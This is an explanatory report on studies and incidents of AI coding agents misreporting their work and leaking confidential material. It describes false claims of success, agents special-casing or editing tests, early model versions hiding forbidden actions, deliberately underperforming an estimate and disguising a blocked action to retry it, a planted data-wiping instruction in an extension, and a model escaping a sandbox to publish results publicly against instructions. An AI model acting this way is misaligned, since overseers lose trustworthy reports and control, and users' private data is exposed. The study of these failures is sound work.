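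The agent may have run the command it cited. By default, `git diff` shows only edits that are not yet staged (marked for the next commit) or committed. The developer says the agent had also pushed code (sent commits to the shared repository). If the forbidden change was already in one of those commits, the command would have printed nothing, and the agent could have mistaken the blank output for proof of a revert. The agent may also never have run the command, and only the session log would show which happened.

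It is similarly unclear whether the agent reverted anything. Al Hasan and Biswas write that it did not, while the developer complained that it "didn't complete the revert". If the agent restored part of a file and then reported the job as finished, its report was still false, but not entirely made up.

### Mistakes, guesses and concealment

An honest mistake, a guess stated as fact, and a deliberate cover-up can all produce the same false statement. Somebody has to check the work record to tell them apart.

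Willison (2025) quotes a case in which Claude Code mistakenly deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The command was meant to remove three project folders, but it also contained a stray `~/`, which is shorthand for the user's home directory. Claude found the error when somebody gave it the log. Nothing about the command suggests that the deletion was deliberate, and anyone who reads the log can confirm the explanation.

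Many false reports are probably guesses, because an agent often has little information about what its commands did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent runs *Make*, a common tool that builds a program by running other scripts, and a deeply nested script leaks and corrupts the user's private key. Neither the user nor the agent can see which files the command touched. The same paper mentions a real agent that reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. If the agent had no sign of the erasure, it had no basis for saying that all was well, though it wasn't hiding anything.

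Old information can have the same effect. In another incident from Al Hasan and Biswas, an agent relied on an eight-day-old notes file instead of the live code. It concluded that a website's login system was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild it. The claim that Lemkin's database was unrecoverable looks like this kind of guess. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have invented the answer or not known about the available options.

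A claim of concealment requires more evidence. The record has to show that the agent recognized a breach, for example by noting in its reasoning that a rule forbade the action, and then took a step that served only to hide the breach. Neither the Replit case nor issue #8549 meets this standard on the public evidence. An agent might fill an empty table with sample records so that a page has something to display, and a user who expected real records would reasonably see a cover-up.

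Al Hasan and Biswas say their label "deception" makes no claim about intent, but they also write that agents manipulate their environment "to feign task completion", which implies intent. They attribute 122 of the 547 incidents to reward exploitation, in which an agent satisfies a visible target, such as a passing test, without solving the underlying problem. This would explain many false claims of success without assuming that the agent planned to deceive. They examined 15 incidents more closely and attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it.

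A user may blame the wrong program. One user, whose case was discussed on Hacker News, had reported that Claude Code kept destroying his unsaved changes. He later found that the cause was a tool he had built himself, which regularly reset the folder to match a remote copy.

### The compromised Amazon Q extension

Sometimes an outsider deliberately plants instructions for an agent. In July 2025, a hacker added text to Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that programmers install in the editor Visual Studio Code. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the text instructed the agent to return the computer to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources. The hacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater".

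AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's build system used a GitHub access token with overly broad permissions. The hacker used it to commit the malicious code to the public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

Amazon published that version on 17 July and learned of the problem from security researchers on 23 July, according to a news report archived as mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025). Amazon's own checks had missed an instruction, written in ordinary English, to wipe its customers' machines. Amazon released a clean version on 24 July.

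AWS confirms in its bulletin that the code was distributed with the extension, although Al Hasan and Biswas write that Amazon "narrowly avoided distributing unsafe code". AWS says that a syntax error stopped the code from running and that no customer's environment was changed. It told customers to remove every installation of version 1.84.0.

If the instructions had worked, the victims would have seen an AI assistant erase their files for no apparent reason. Their complaints would have looked like the many other reports of destructive agents. Only the extension's code history would have shown that the model was following a stranger's instructions.

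### Why a confession is weak evidence of motive

When someone asks an agent why it did something, the model generates new text from the conversation so far, including the question, which may already contain an accusation. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. The agent admitted all of this and added that it had panicked when it got empty results from the database.

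A person might give the same explanation after a disaster at work, and language models learn from a great deal of text in which people apologise. Neither Lemkin nor anyone else can tell from the reply whether it describes what caused the deletion or is only a likely way to continue a conversation with an angry customer.

The Replit agent's confession also overstated the damage. "I destroyed months of work in seconds", the agent wrote, but Lemkin had the data back the next day. People tend to believe an admission because the speaker loses something by making it, but a model loses nothing, and it can exaggerate its guilt as easily as its success. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knows to challenge such statements.

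Confessions are still useful when others can check what they describe. In one incident from Al Hasan and Biswas, an agent working on type errors (mismatches between kinds of data) admitted that it had been turning code into comments, which the computer ignores, instead of fixing it. Anyone can open the files and look for the disabled lines, which would confirm what the agent did but not why it did it.

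The reasoning a model writes during a task is better evidence than a later apology, because no accusation has shaped it yet, but it can also be unreliable. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions on the real internet. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic altered the transcript to make the real setting more obvious, the model still took offensive actions, so the stated belief doesn't fully explain what it did.

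### Concealment by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview

The strongest published evidence of concealment comes from the system card that Anthropic released for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. In rare cases during internal testing, early versions of this model took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden, then tried to hide them.

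In one case, the model accidentally got the exact answer to an estimation question by a method that the rules prohibited. Instead of reporting this, it worked out its own answer and reasoned explicitly that its final submission shouldn't be too accurate. In another, it edited files it had no permission to edit and took extra steps to keep the edits out of the project's change history. In a third, an automated safeguard blocked one of the model's actions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the same action and tried again, but another safeguard stopped it.

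All three cases differ from a careless claim that a revert had worked, because each includes some sign that the model had registered the rule or the risk of discovery. The change-history case is especially hard to explain as a mistake, because keeping the edits out of the history did not help with the task, though editing the files may have.

Anthropic estimates that these episodes occur in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Separately, an automated review found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and no clear cases in the final version of the model.

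Like the issue counts, these rates include only detected cases, and the transcript reviewer counted only clear instances. Anthropic warns that the rate may be higher where covering something up is a more obvious option. Ordinary false reports, in which an agent claims a fix it never made, are far more common than cover-ups.

The researchers also examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text. Features are patterns in these numbers that each tend to appear with a particular concept. During the episodes, features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning. Anthropic concludes that these early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where the text was ambiguous.

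This is better evidence than a confession because it comes from the moment of the act and wasn't prompted by an accusing question. But the label on a feature is the researchers' interpretation, and a feature associated with concealment might also become active when a model is only processing a rule against hiding things. "Aware" is a strong word for such a correlation. Still, together with the model's written reasoning and its extra steps to avoid discovery, the analysis makes concealment the most plausible explanation.

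Anthropic is fairly confident that these versions were trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means, and none of this establishes that the model had a secret goal of its own. The estimation case fits that explanation, since an implausibly exact answer would have revealed the prohibited method. In other serious incidents, such as publishing technical details on public websites, these versions acted recklessly but made no apparent attempt to hide anything.

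Anthropic admits that it didn't know how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them internally. The trouble arose in long sessions on networked computers, which its automated tests didn't imitate well. The company called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning that its behaviour best matched its developers' intentions, but said it probably also carried the greatest alignment risk. People give a more capable model harder work and watch it less closely, so a rare cover-up can do more harm and is less likely to be discovered.

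### Newer models and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later models have not clearly improved on Mythos Preview. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, rates Mythos 5's behaviour as slightly worse than Mythos Preview's but better than that of most earlier Claude models. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the same card shows a large gain over the older Sonnet 4.6 in the honesty of code summaries. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties.

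By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after recent incident disclosures. This judgement concerns severe harm in general and does not measure how often the model hides its mistakes. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which it made the default Fable model in Claude Code on 9 November 2026.

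OpenAI published more favourable results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

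Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. It also noted the limits of monitoring and signs that the model can recognise a test. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model is harder to monitor through its written reasoning. This matters for false reports because written reasoning exposed Mythos Preview in the estimation case. If a model's reasoning reveals less, a lower count of flags could partly mean that more false reports are going undetected.

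Later in September, OpenAI shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), it did so because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This suggests that good behaviour in one version may not carry over to the next, since OpenAI had claimed staying within scope as one of GPT-6 Astra's improvements only weeks before. The decision isn't evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra lied about its work, because an agent can exceed its permissions and report this openly.

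## How often work reports are wrong or incomplete

Ordinary false reports, unlike cover-ups, are common. In a random sample of 435 work reports, more than a third contained at least one false claim. Rates in other studies range from zero to about 40%, mostly because the studies count different things.

### Misreports that developers objected to

The largest count comes from Tang and colleagues, who used a language model, GPT-5.4, to search their 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected or pushed back against an agent. The model proposed 29,896 episodes, then discarded nearly half in a second pass because the conversation didn't support them. Two annotators read 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% of those to be genuine.

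In 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640, the agent misreported the state of its own work, typically by claiming success too early. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misunderstanding the request (26.95%) were more common. The categories overlap. In more than a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent also broke a rule set by the developer, for example by reporting a requirement as met when the required file was missing.

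In one session, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. In the next message, the developer reported an error from trying to add an extra IP address. The database had no column to store the address.

This false report is in the data only because the developer complained about it in the chat. The 22.58% is therefore a share of complaints and doesn't measure how often reports were false. Agents seldom corrected themselves unprompted, doing so in only about 45 of the 1,504 episodes of all kinds that had a visible resolution.

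Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, while the share of episodes involving misreports rose. The number of misreports per message could still have fallen. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 60 per thousand messages and the share rose from 20% to 25%, misreports would fall from 20 to 15 per thousand messages.

The share of misreports may also have risen partly because people changed tools. Misreports make up 26.66% of episodes with agents that run in a terminal and 20.36% of episodes with agents inside a code editor, and the terminal sessions are concentrated late in the period. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

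### Setting a report beside its record

Yang and colleagues checked each claim in a report against the work record. An annotator looked in the record for evidence about the same object, conditions and version as the claim. A claim counted as false if the record contradicted it or if the claim went further than the record could support. A missing test alone didn't make a claim false, and claims that the record couldn't settle stayed unresolved.

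Their case of the missing database tables shows how a claim can go wrong even though the agent did real work. The agent had added calls to a routine for creating the tables, but the routine discarded its instructions because each chunk began with a comment. Here is a simplified chunk, which isn't from the user's project:

```sql
-- Remembers how far the program has read
CREATE TABLE progress (position INTEGER);
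```

The two hyphens mark a comment for human readers, and the line below the comment creates a table. A routine that skips every chunk starting with two hyphens also skips that line.

| What the agent claimed | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It had changed the code to initialise the database | The new calls | Supported |
| The tables would now exist | A routine that discards every instruction for creating them | Contradicted |

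Anyone who glanced at the diff would see the new calls and could easily assume that the tables existed too. An accurate report would have said that the calls were in place but that somebody still had to check for the tables.

### Four kinds of false claim

To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 of the misreports that Tang and colleagues had identified. They kept the cases in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 claims:

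| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | Reporting "Done" after sending the change to a different repository from the one the pull request used |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Reporting that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14 when it had grown to 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Blaming one audio component for a silent player without ruling out the others |
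| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Calling a new version "deployed and healthy" because the previous version had passed a health check |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong in two categories.

False claims of success often came with real work and passing tests. The agent that reported "Done" had run 225 tests successfully. In another case, an agent rebuilt a plug-in and started it in 19 milliseconds, using a mock in place of the real program. It told the user the plug-in would now start without hanging, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

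Users found these errors in ordinary ways, such as restarting a server or noticing an odd number. The user with the to-do list asked, "wait, how did we suddenly go from 6 pending to 14?" The proportions in the table therefore depend partly on how easy each kind of error is to notice. A user who restarts a server soon learns that a fix has failed, but may never test an agent's explanation of what caused the fault, so faulty explanations are probably more common than the table's 12.4%.

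### 162 of 435 reports

Yang and colleagues estimated the overall rate from the random sample instead of the admitted errors. They found at least one false claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one false claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more, so a reader who finds one has good reason to look for others.

The 37.24% figure doesn't measure harm, because a miscounted to-do list makes a report false just as a security fix that never reached the live system does. The figure could also be too low, since the researchers counted a report as sound if its only doubtful claims stayed unresolved. They took one report from each session, so a session with twenty reports had the same weight as a session with one. They describe the figure as a result for their sample, not an estimate for the whole collection.

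They measured the messages and time spent dealing with false claims in 286 of the challenged cases. On average, each case took 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, because a minority of long cases pulled the averages up. A tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. The recorded time excludes the gaps between the agent's output and the user's next message, so it leaves out most of the time the developer spent reading, testing and typing.

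Users also showed more annoyance in these cases. A language model labelled 40.28% of their messages as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. The false claim may not be the only reason, because people are also annoyed when their software still doesn't work.

### How FaithDetector checks a report

Yang and colleagues also automated the comparison with a tool called FaithDetector. It gives GPT-6 Astra a complete report and the work record up to when the report was written. The model picks out the checkable claims, looks for evidence about each in the record, and returns a verdict with the relevant excerpts and its reasons. The four categories guide the search. For a claim of success, for example, the model has to check which requirements and conditions the evidence covers.

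The researchers compared FaithDetector with a baseline in which the same model received the same material and a single question: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both on 2,356 claims that their annotators had been able to settle. The paper gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Method | False claims caught, of 484 | Sound claims flagged, of 1,872 |
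|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 |
| Baseline | 289 | 78 |

The headline score, a macro-F1 of 93.06%, combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the tool flags. For FaithDetector,

precision = 421 / (421 + 42) = 90.9%

recall = 421 / 484 = 87.0%

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 88.9%

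F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. It is 97.2% for recognising sound claims and 88.9% for the other class. The average of the two, called macro-F1, is about 93%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline.

Macro-F1 gives the false claims as much weight as the sound ones, even though false claims are rarer. A tool that never flagged anything would be right on 79% of these claims, the share that are sound, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44%. Despite its score of 93.06%, FaithDetector missed 13% of the false claims (63 of 484).

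Some of FaithDetector's catches require close reading. One agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch and the baseline did not. Some of FaithDetector's false alarms occur because it is too strict. An agent reported that installing a project's libraries had created a certain file, as the installer normally does, and FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file.

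The score probably overstates the tool's performance somewhat. The same team devised the categories, labelled the claims and built the detector, and it acknowledges that the labels and the detector may share errors. The test also covered only claims that the annotators had picked out of the reports, so it doesn't measure how many false claims both the annotators and the tool missed. All the sessions came from public repositories, and nobody has tested FaithDetector on closed corporate work.

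A similar check failed in another study. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge claims that simple text matching couldn't link to the record. They then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of the claims as supported, but the human check rejected 37 of those. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about how often reports were false. The claims left over after text matching may have been unusually hard to judge, so it isn't clear how much of the difference from FaithDetector comes from the model. But an AI checker that accepts most claims would make agents' reports look far more accurate than they are.

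### What reports leave out

A report can be accurate in every claim and still omit something the developer needs to know. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured omissions on 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent investigated the bug, fixed it, ran tests, and assessed the remaining risks.

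After each stage, a language model listed facts from the full work record, such as failed attempts and known risks, and wrote questions about some of them. A model acting as the reader answered each question from the full record, and separately from only the user's instructions and the agent's reports so far. A correct answer earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point. The measure of omission is the difference in accuracy over 4,799 questions:

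gap = accuracy from the full record − accuracy from the reports

gap = 0.927 − 0.520 = 0.407

In 30 of the tasks, the final code passed hidden tests that confirmed the fix. For the last stage of those tasks, the gap was 0.348 (0.919 − 0.571), so a successful repair doesn't guarantee an informative report. By that stage, the user had just asked the agent to assess the risks, and the gap could be wider in reports written without such a request.

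One omitted fact was a risk in Django, a framework for building websites. Normally, when someone changes their password, Django logs out their other devices. The agent's fix relied on a new method that some websites' customised user accounts might lack. On those sites, a person who changed their password and then opened the site on another device would get a server error (HTTP 500) instead of being logged out. The agent worked this out during the task but left what would trigger the error out of its reports. The reader explained the risk correctly in all three attempts when working from the full record, but in none when working from the reports. Xu and colleagues found the omission by comparing the reports with the full record, and they don't claim that it misled a real supervisor.

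The agents could answer 93.6% of the questions when asked directly, but a developer would have to know there was something to ask about.

Two annotators examined a sample of the facts that the reader couldn't recover from the reports. They estimated that the reports mentioned 55% to 59% of these facts in too little detail to answer the question, and omitted 34% to 42% entirely. Adding a bare mention to a report made no measurable difference to the reader's accuracy.

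Reports can also be improved without making them longer. When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the reports from the full record at about the same total length, accuracy on that set of questions rose from 0.672 to 0.755.

A report that closed the gap completely would have to be nearly as detailed as the log, so it wouldn't be useful. For example, one question was about a test run that failed before it started, after the agent had temporarily removed its own changes. The agent restored them and ran the tests again, and most reviewers wouldn't need to know this. But minor details like these don't explain most of the gap. Two language models independently judged which questions in a sample would matter to a supervisor, and the gap on the questions that both chose was 0.361, though human supervisors might choose different questions.

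The 37 tasks weren't randomly selected and included too few difficult ones. One model, HY4-preview, did the programming, wrote the questions, answered them and did much of the grading, so its quirks could have affected every step. The researchers repeated the measurement on the same work with a DeepSeek model in place of HY4-preview and got a gap of 0.398.

In 5,851 real sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final reports referred to about one in eleven of the logged actions. The reports were more complete than this figure suggests, because each claim could match only one action. "I updated all the forms" would count as reporting one edit, even if the agent had made a dozen. The researchers also compared only the last message with the whole session's actions, although the agent may have reported earlier work in earlier messages. Their result measures how much a report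 compresses the work, but the questions Xu and colleagues asked are a better guide to whether the report leaves out anything important.

### Reports in staged tests

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested whether an agent would hide a failure it couldn't avoid, and found that it didn't in any of 36 runs in a pilot study. The agent used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and had to repair programs whose tests contradicted each other, so no honest solution could pass them all. In 23 runs, it reported that the job wasn't done. In the other 13, it reported that the job was done but disclosed the failure or its changes to the tests.

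With only 36 runs, the true rate could still be well above zero. If the agent hid failures in 8% of runs, the chance of seeing none would be about 5% (0.92³⁶). The pilot is therefore good evidence against rates above 8% for this model on these simple tasks, but not against a rate of one in 20.

In nine of the runs, the agent edited the contradictory test and then declared the job done, but it disclosed the edit each time. Someone who looked only at its actions would have counted nine false reports. Some of the disclosures described the edit too favorably. In one, the agent wrote that it had "fixed a typo in the regression test". Yang and colleagues might have counted that as a false claim, since the contradiction in the test was deliberate.

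Ghosh then gave three larger Claude models tasks in which one test demanded a wrong answer. In 55 runs, the agent passed by writing code that treated the faulty test as a special case. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 didn't mention the special case in any of their 52 runs before Ghosh asked for a final report. They had mostly written nothing, so these were omissions, not false statements. When Ghosh asked for a final report with anything the user should know, the agent disclosed the special case in all 55 runs. Whether a study finds complete disclosure or none can therefore depend on whether it asks for such a report.

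The timing of a check also affects what it finds. In 5 of 40 runs in another experiment, Sonnet 5.5 wrote a report claiming that the tests passed before it had run them. The tests then failed, and the agent corrected all five reports before it finished, so a check of only the final reports would have found no false claims.

The tasks were much larger in *AgentSWE* by Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), where coding agents had to build new AI agents, add features to existing ones or improve their scores. The researchers compared the coding agents' final reports with their logs, code and test feedback. According to these records, 6 of 42 reports on new agents falsely claimed that the work was complete, as did 3 of 19 reports on improved agents. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

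Nine false reports out of 61 is a low rate considering how poor the work was. The best builder of new agents averaged 19.1 points out of 100 on cases it hadn't seen. But a report counted as false only if the builder's own records contradicted it, and those records often looked good. Eleven of the new agents scored at least 90 on the example cases their builders could see but averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones. A builder that reported its success on the examples would have been accurate, even though its agent barely worked.

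The software the builders produced could misreport its results too. In 13 of the 33 projects where a builder delivered new features, the finished agent reported outcomes that its logs or data contradicted. One documentation tool reported that its work was complete when four of the five required kinds of output were empty.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | What it counts | Rate | When a case counts |
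|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes of developer pushback | 22.58% of 16,118 | The developer's objection shows that the agent misreported its work |
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports | 37.24% of 435 | The record contradicts or doesn't support at least one claim |
| Ghosh, pilot | Runs on impossible tasks | 0 of 36 | The agent declares success and hides a failure it has evidence of |
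| Wang and colleagues, builders | Final reports | 9 of 61 | The builder's records contradict a claim of completion |
| Wang and colleagues, delivered agents | Projects with new features | 13 of 33 | The finished agent's logs or data contradict an outcome it reported |

Differences in definition alone could produce much of the spread. The report about the database tables is false by the standard of Yang and colleagues, but it wouldn't count as a hidden failure in Ghosh's pilot because the agent hadn't seen the fix fail. A miscounted to-do list would be neither a hidden failure in Ghosh's pilot nor one of the false claims of completion that Wang and colleagues looked for.

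The error rate also depends on whether a study counts claims, reports or projects. In the data used to test FaithDetector, 484 of 2,356 claims were false, or about 21%, but 37% of reports in the full sample contained a false claim. A report with more claims has more chances to be wrong. Wang and colleagues ran each finished agent on six cases and counted the project if misreporting appeared in any of them. If each run independently had an 8% chance of a misreport, about 13 of 33 projects would be counted.

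The studies also observed different people and tasks. Tang and colleagues found about 18 misreporting episodes per 100 sessions, while Yang and colleagues found false claims in 37 of every 100 reports, and a session can contain many reports. The two samples only partly overlap, but the difference suggests that developers let many false claims pass without objecting. Some will have been too minor to mention, and developers presumably believed others. The staged tests don't depend on anyone objecting, but their tasks are artificial, and Ghosh's were also much shorter than most real projects.

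The three studies of real sessions aren't independent, because they all draw on SWE-chat, a public collection of logs from developers who opted in. Tang and colleagues also use a second source. Anything unusual about SWE-chat, such as its many early adopters, would affect all three studies.

The studies also cover different generations of models. According to Tang and colleagues, the SWE-chat sessions date from January to April 2026, and Claude models wrote nearly all of the responses whose model is known. The 37.24% figure therefore describes agents that are now several releases old. Wang and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Ghosh tested the Claude 5.5 models, and only on short, impossible tasks. FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra, but none of these studies measured how accurately that model reports its own work.

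## Confidential material exposed by assistants

An assistant can expose confidential material even when it does its task correctly and reports its work truthfully. The tests pass and the product looks right, so the owner of the material may not learn of the exposure until an outsider points it out or misuses the material.

An assistant may send confidential material to the AI company that runs the model, publish it to complete a task, or give it to a person or another agent with no right to it. The software around the model can also upload or save material without any instruction from the model.

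### Passwords sent to an AI service

Most coding agents run commands on the developer's machine, but the model usually runs on the AI company's servers. When the agent opens a file, the software adds the text to the conversation and sends it to the model with the next request. In this arrangement, the agent sends the AI company any password it reads.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case uncovered by AI Scout, a monitoring product from the security company NordLayer. A quality assurance engineer asked an assistant to examine some proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed it to a configuration file for an access token to GitLab, a code-hosting service. The same file held production passwords, a token for the human resources system, and credentials for a business intelligence service. An invented file of this kind might look like this:

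```
GITLAB_TOKEN=example-1
PRODUCTION_PASSWORD=example-2
HR_SYSTEM_TOKEN=example-3
REPORTING_PASSWORD=example-4
```

The assistant needed only the first line of the file, but it read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an outside AI service. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika says that agents don't retain rules between sessions, so the same project instructions kept leading to the same mistake. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant retrieved all of the computer's environment variables (settings that running programs can read), which contained more passwords.

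In one session, the assistant wrote "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output" and recommended replacing them, a useful warning if the engineer read it. Unlike the Replit agent's claim to have panicked, this admission is easy to check by looking for the secrets in the session log.

NordLayer, which sells a product for detecting such cases, doesn't name the employer, so outsiders can't confirm the details. But the behaviour is easy to reproduce. Kevin Roleke describes on his personal blog how he put realistic fake secrets in six projects and recorded everything that coding agents sent to Anthropic and OpenAI. When he asked the agents to look around the code and help him set it up, every agent sent at least one secret from each project on every run. An agent given that request is very likely to open the configuration files, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in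 other work.

Whether this counts as disclosure depends on what the employer has agreed to. A firm that pays for a coding agent has accepted that its code will go to the AI company, but it may never have approved sending the password for its staff records. Because the secret reaches only one company's servers, strangers can't simply download it, but outside researchers can't find it either. In NordLayer's case, only the assistant, the engineer and the monitoring software could have detected it.

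### The screenshots that Glow Labs found

On 29 September 2026, Glow Labs, the research arm of the security company Glow, reported in *PixelLeak* that developers at over 300 organisations had published more than 13,000 internal images in more than 900 public GitHub repositories. The organisations include one of the world's largest technology companies, a leading AI laboratory and a Fortune 500 travel company, none of which Glow names.

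The cases that Glow investigated began with a routine request for before-and-after pictures, which developers often attach when they change how a page looks so that the reviewer can see the difference. GitHub let people attach images to a pull request in a web browser, but coding agents work from the command line, and GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach images. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) explains that agents first tried a private repository in the developer's personal account. When the upload failed or the reviewers couldn't see the images, the agents created a public repository and put the images there.

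Glow reproduced this in its laboratory with Claude Code running Opus 5. It asked the agent to change the header colour in a private version of the game Minesweeper and show the result. The agent made a new public repository and uploaded two screenshots. In its reasoning, it noted that GitHub couldn't display images from a private repository in a pull request's description, and that the project's repository was required to contain only the file `index.html`. It concluded that only hosting the images elsewhere would satisfy both conditions.

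The agent had understood that the project was private. But in the passage Glow quotes, it treats privacy only as a technical obstacle, because reviewers would see a broken image, and never considers whether strangers should see the screenshots. It doesn't try to hide what it did. The developer had asked for visible pictures and presumably hadn't thought to add that only colleagues should see them.

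This single demonstration doesn't show how often an agent would make the same choice. The rule about `index.html` also made the public repository more attractive by ruling out keeping the images with the code. Glow says the reasoning is representative of agents at many of the affected organisations, but Mynavi News notes that Glow hasn't published how it found or counted the images, so outsiders can't check that claim.

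Some of the images showed much more sensitive material than a game. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a repair to an internal billing screen. The agent published screenshots of a utility company's billing records, and the screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. Images from a financial services firm showed its internal treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client. Two screen recordings were walkthroughs of the console the firm uses to move money.

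At about a third of the organisations, developers were running gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code review. At several large organisations, the agent found the tool and chose to use it. Elsewhere, developers may have installed it themselves, so agents' decisions may not account for all 13,000 images. At a payments company, four employees had their own gitshot repositories. Colleagues may have recommended the tool to one another, or several agents may have found it independently.

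The most complete leak was at a software vendor, where agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill (written instructions that agents can reuse) to be applied to every development task. The agents uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with summaries of features weeks or months from release. They repeated the mistake because they had recorded it as good practice, unlike NordLayer's assistant, which repeated a mistake because it kept no memory of earlier sessions.

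### Why security teams missed the screenshots

In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository an employee had created under their own username. A company's security team normally watches the company's GitHub organisation (the shared account that holds its repositories), which doesn't include employees' personal accounts. The manufacturer's agent also ran on the employee's laptop, so the company's GitHub organisation held no sign of the leak.

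Searching the personal accounts might not have been enough. Glow warns that scanners read text, not images, so they can miss a customer's name in a screenshot. Images attached to a release (a packaged version of a program) also don't appear in the ordinary list of files, so the repository can look empty. Glow advises companies to start with everyone who contributes to their private code and check all of those people's accounts, including those of people who have left.

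The reviewers were better placed than the security teams to notice the exposure, because the agents had published the images for them to look at. But an image in a pull request looks the same wherever it is stored, so a reviewer would have had to check its address to discover that anyone could open it.

Glow began notifying organisations on 9 September. If the software vendor's first screenshots were still online then, they had been public for about two months. GitHub had already removed the original obstacle on 1 September, when it released a version of its command-line program that can attach files to pull requests. GitHub says coding agents can use the feature, but it requires write access and doesn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines. The feature doesn't delete old images, and an agent with a saved skill may keep following it.

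Glow hasn't said whether any outsiders took the images, so the known harm is exposure, not theft. Glow sells security for AI on employees' computers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* quotes its advice that security teams, not individual developers, should control whether agents can work unattended. The article relies on Glow's findings without independently confirming them. Still, the images were public and Glow told the affected organisations, so it is unlikely that the leak was invented, even if the exact count is uncertain.

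### Publication against the user's instructions

Most of the developers in Glow's cases seem to have given no instructions about privacy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the instruction was explicit. Staff were testing an internal model built to work for long periods without supervision. Its task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service.

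The contest's own instructions ask participants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, so the model opened one in the contest's public repository. To do this, it spent an hour finding a way out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. The model may have treated a general rule in the contest's documents as part of its goal, but the hour of effort makes it hard to describe the upload as a slip.

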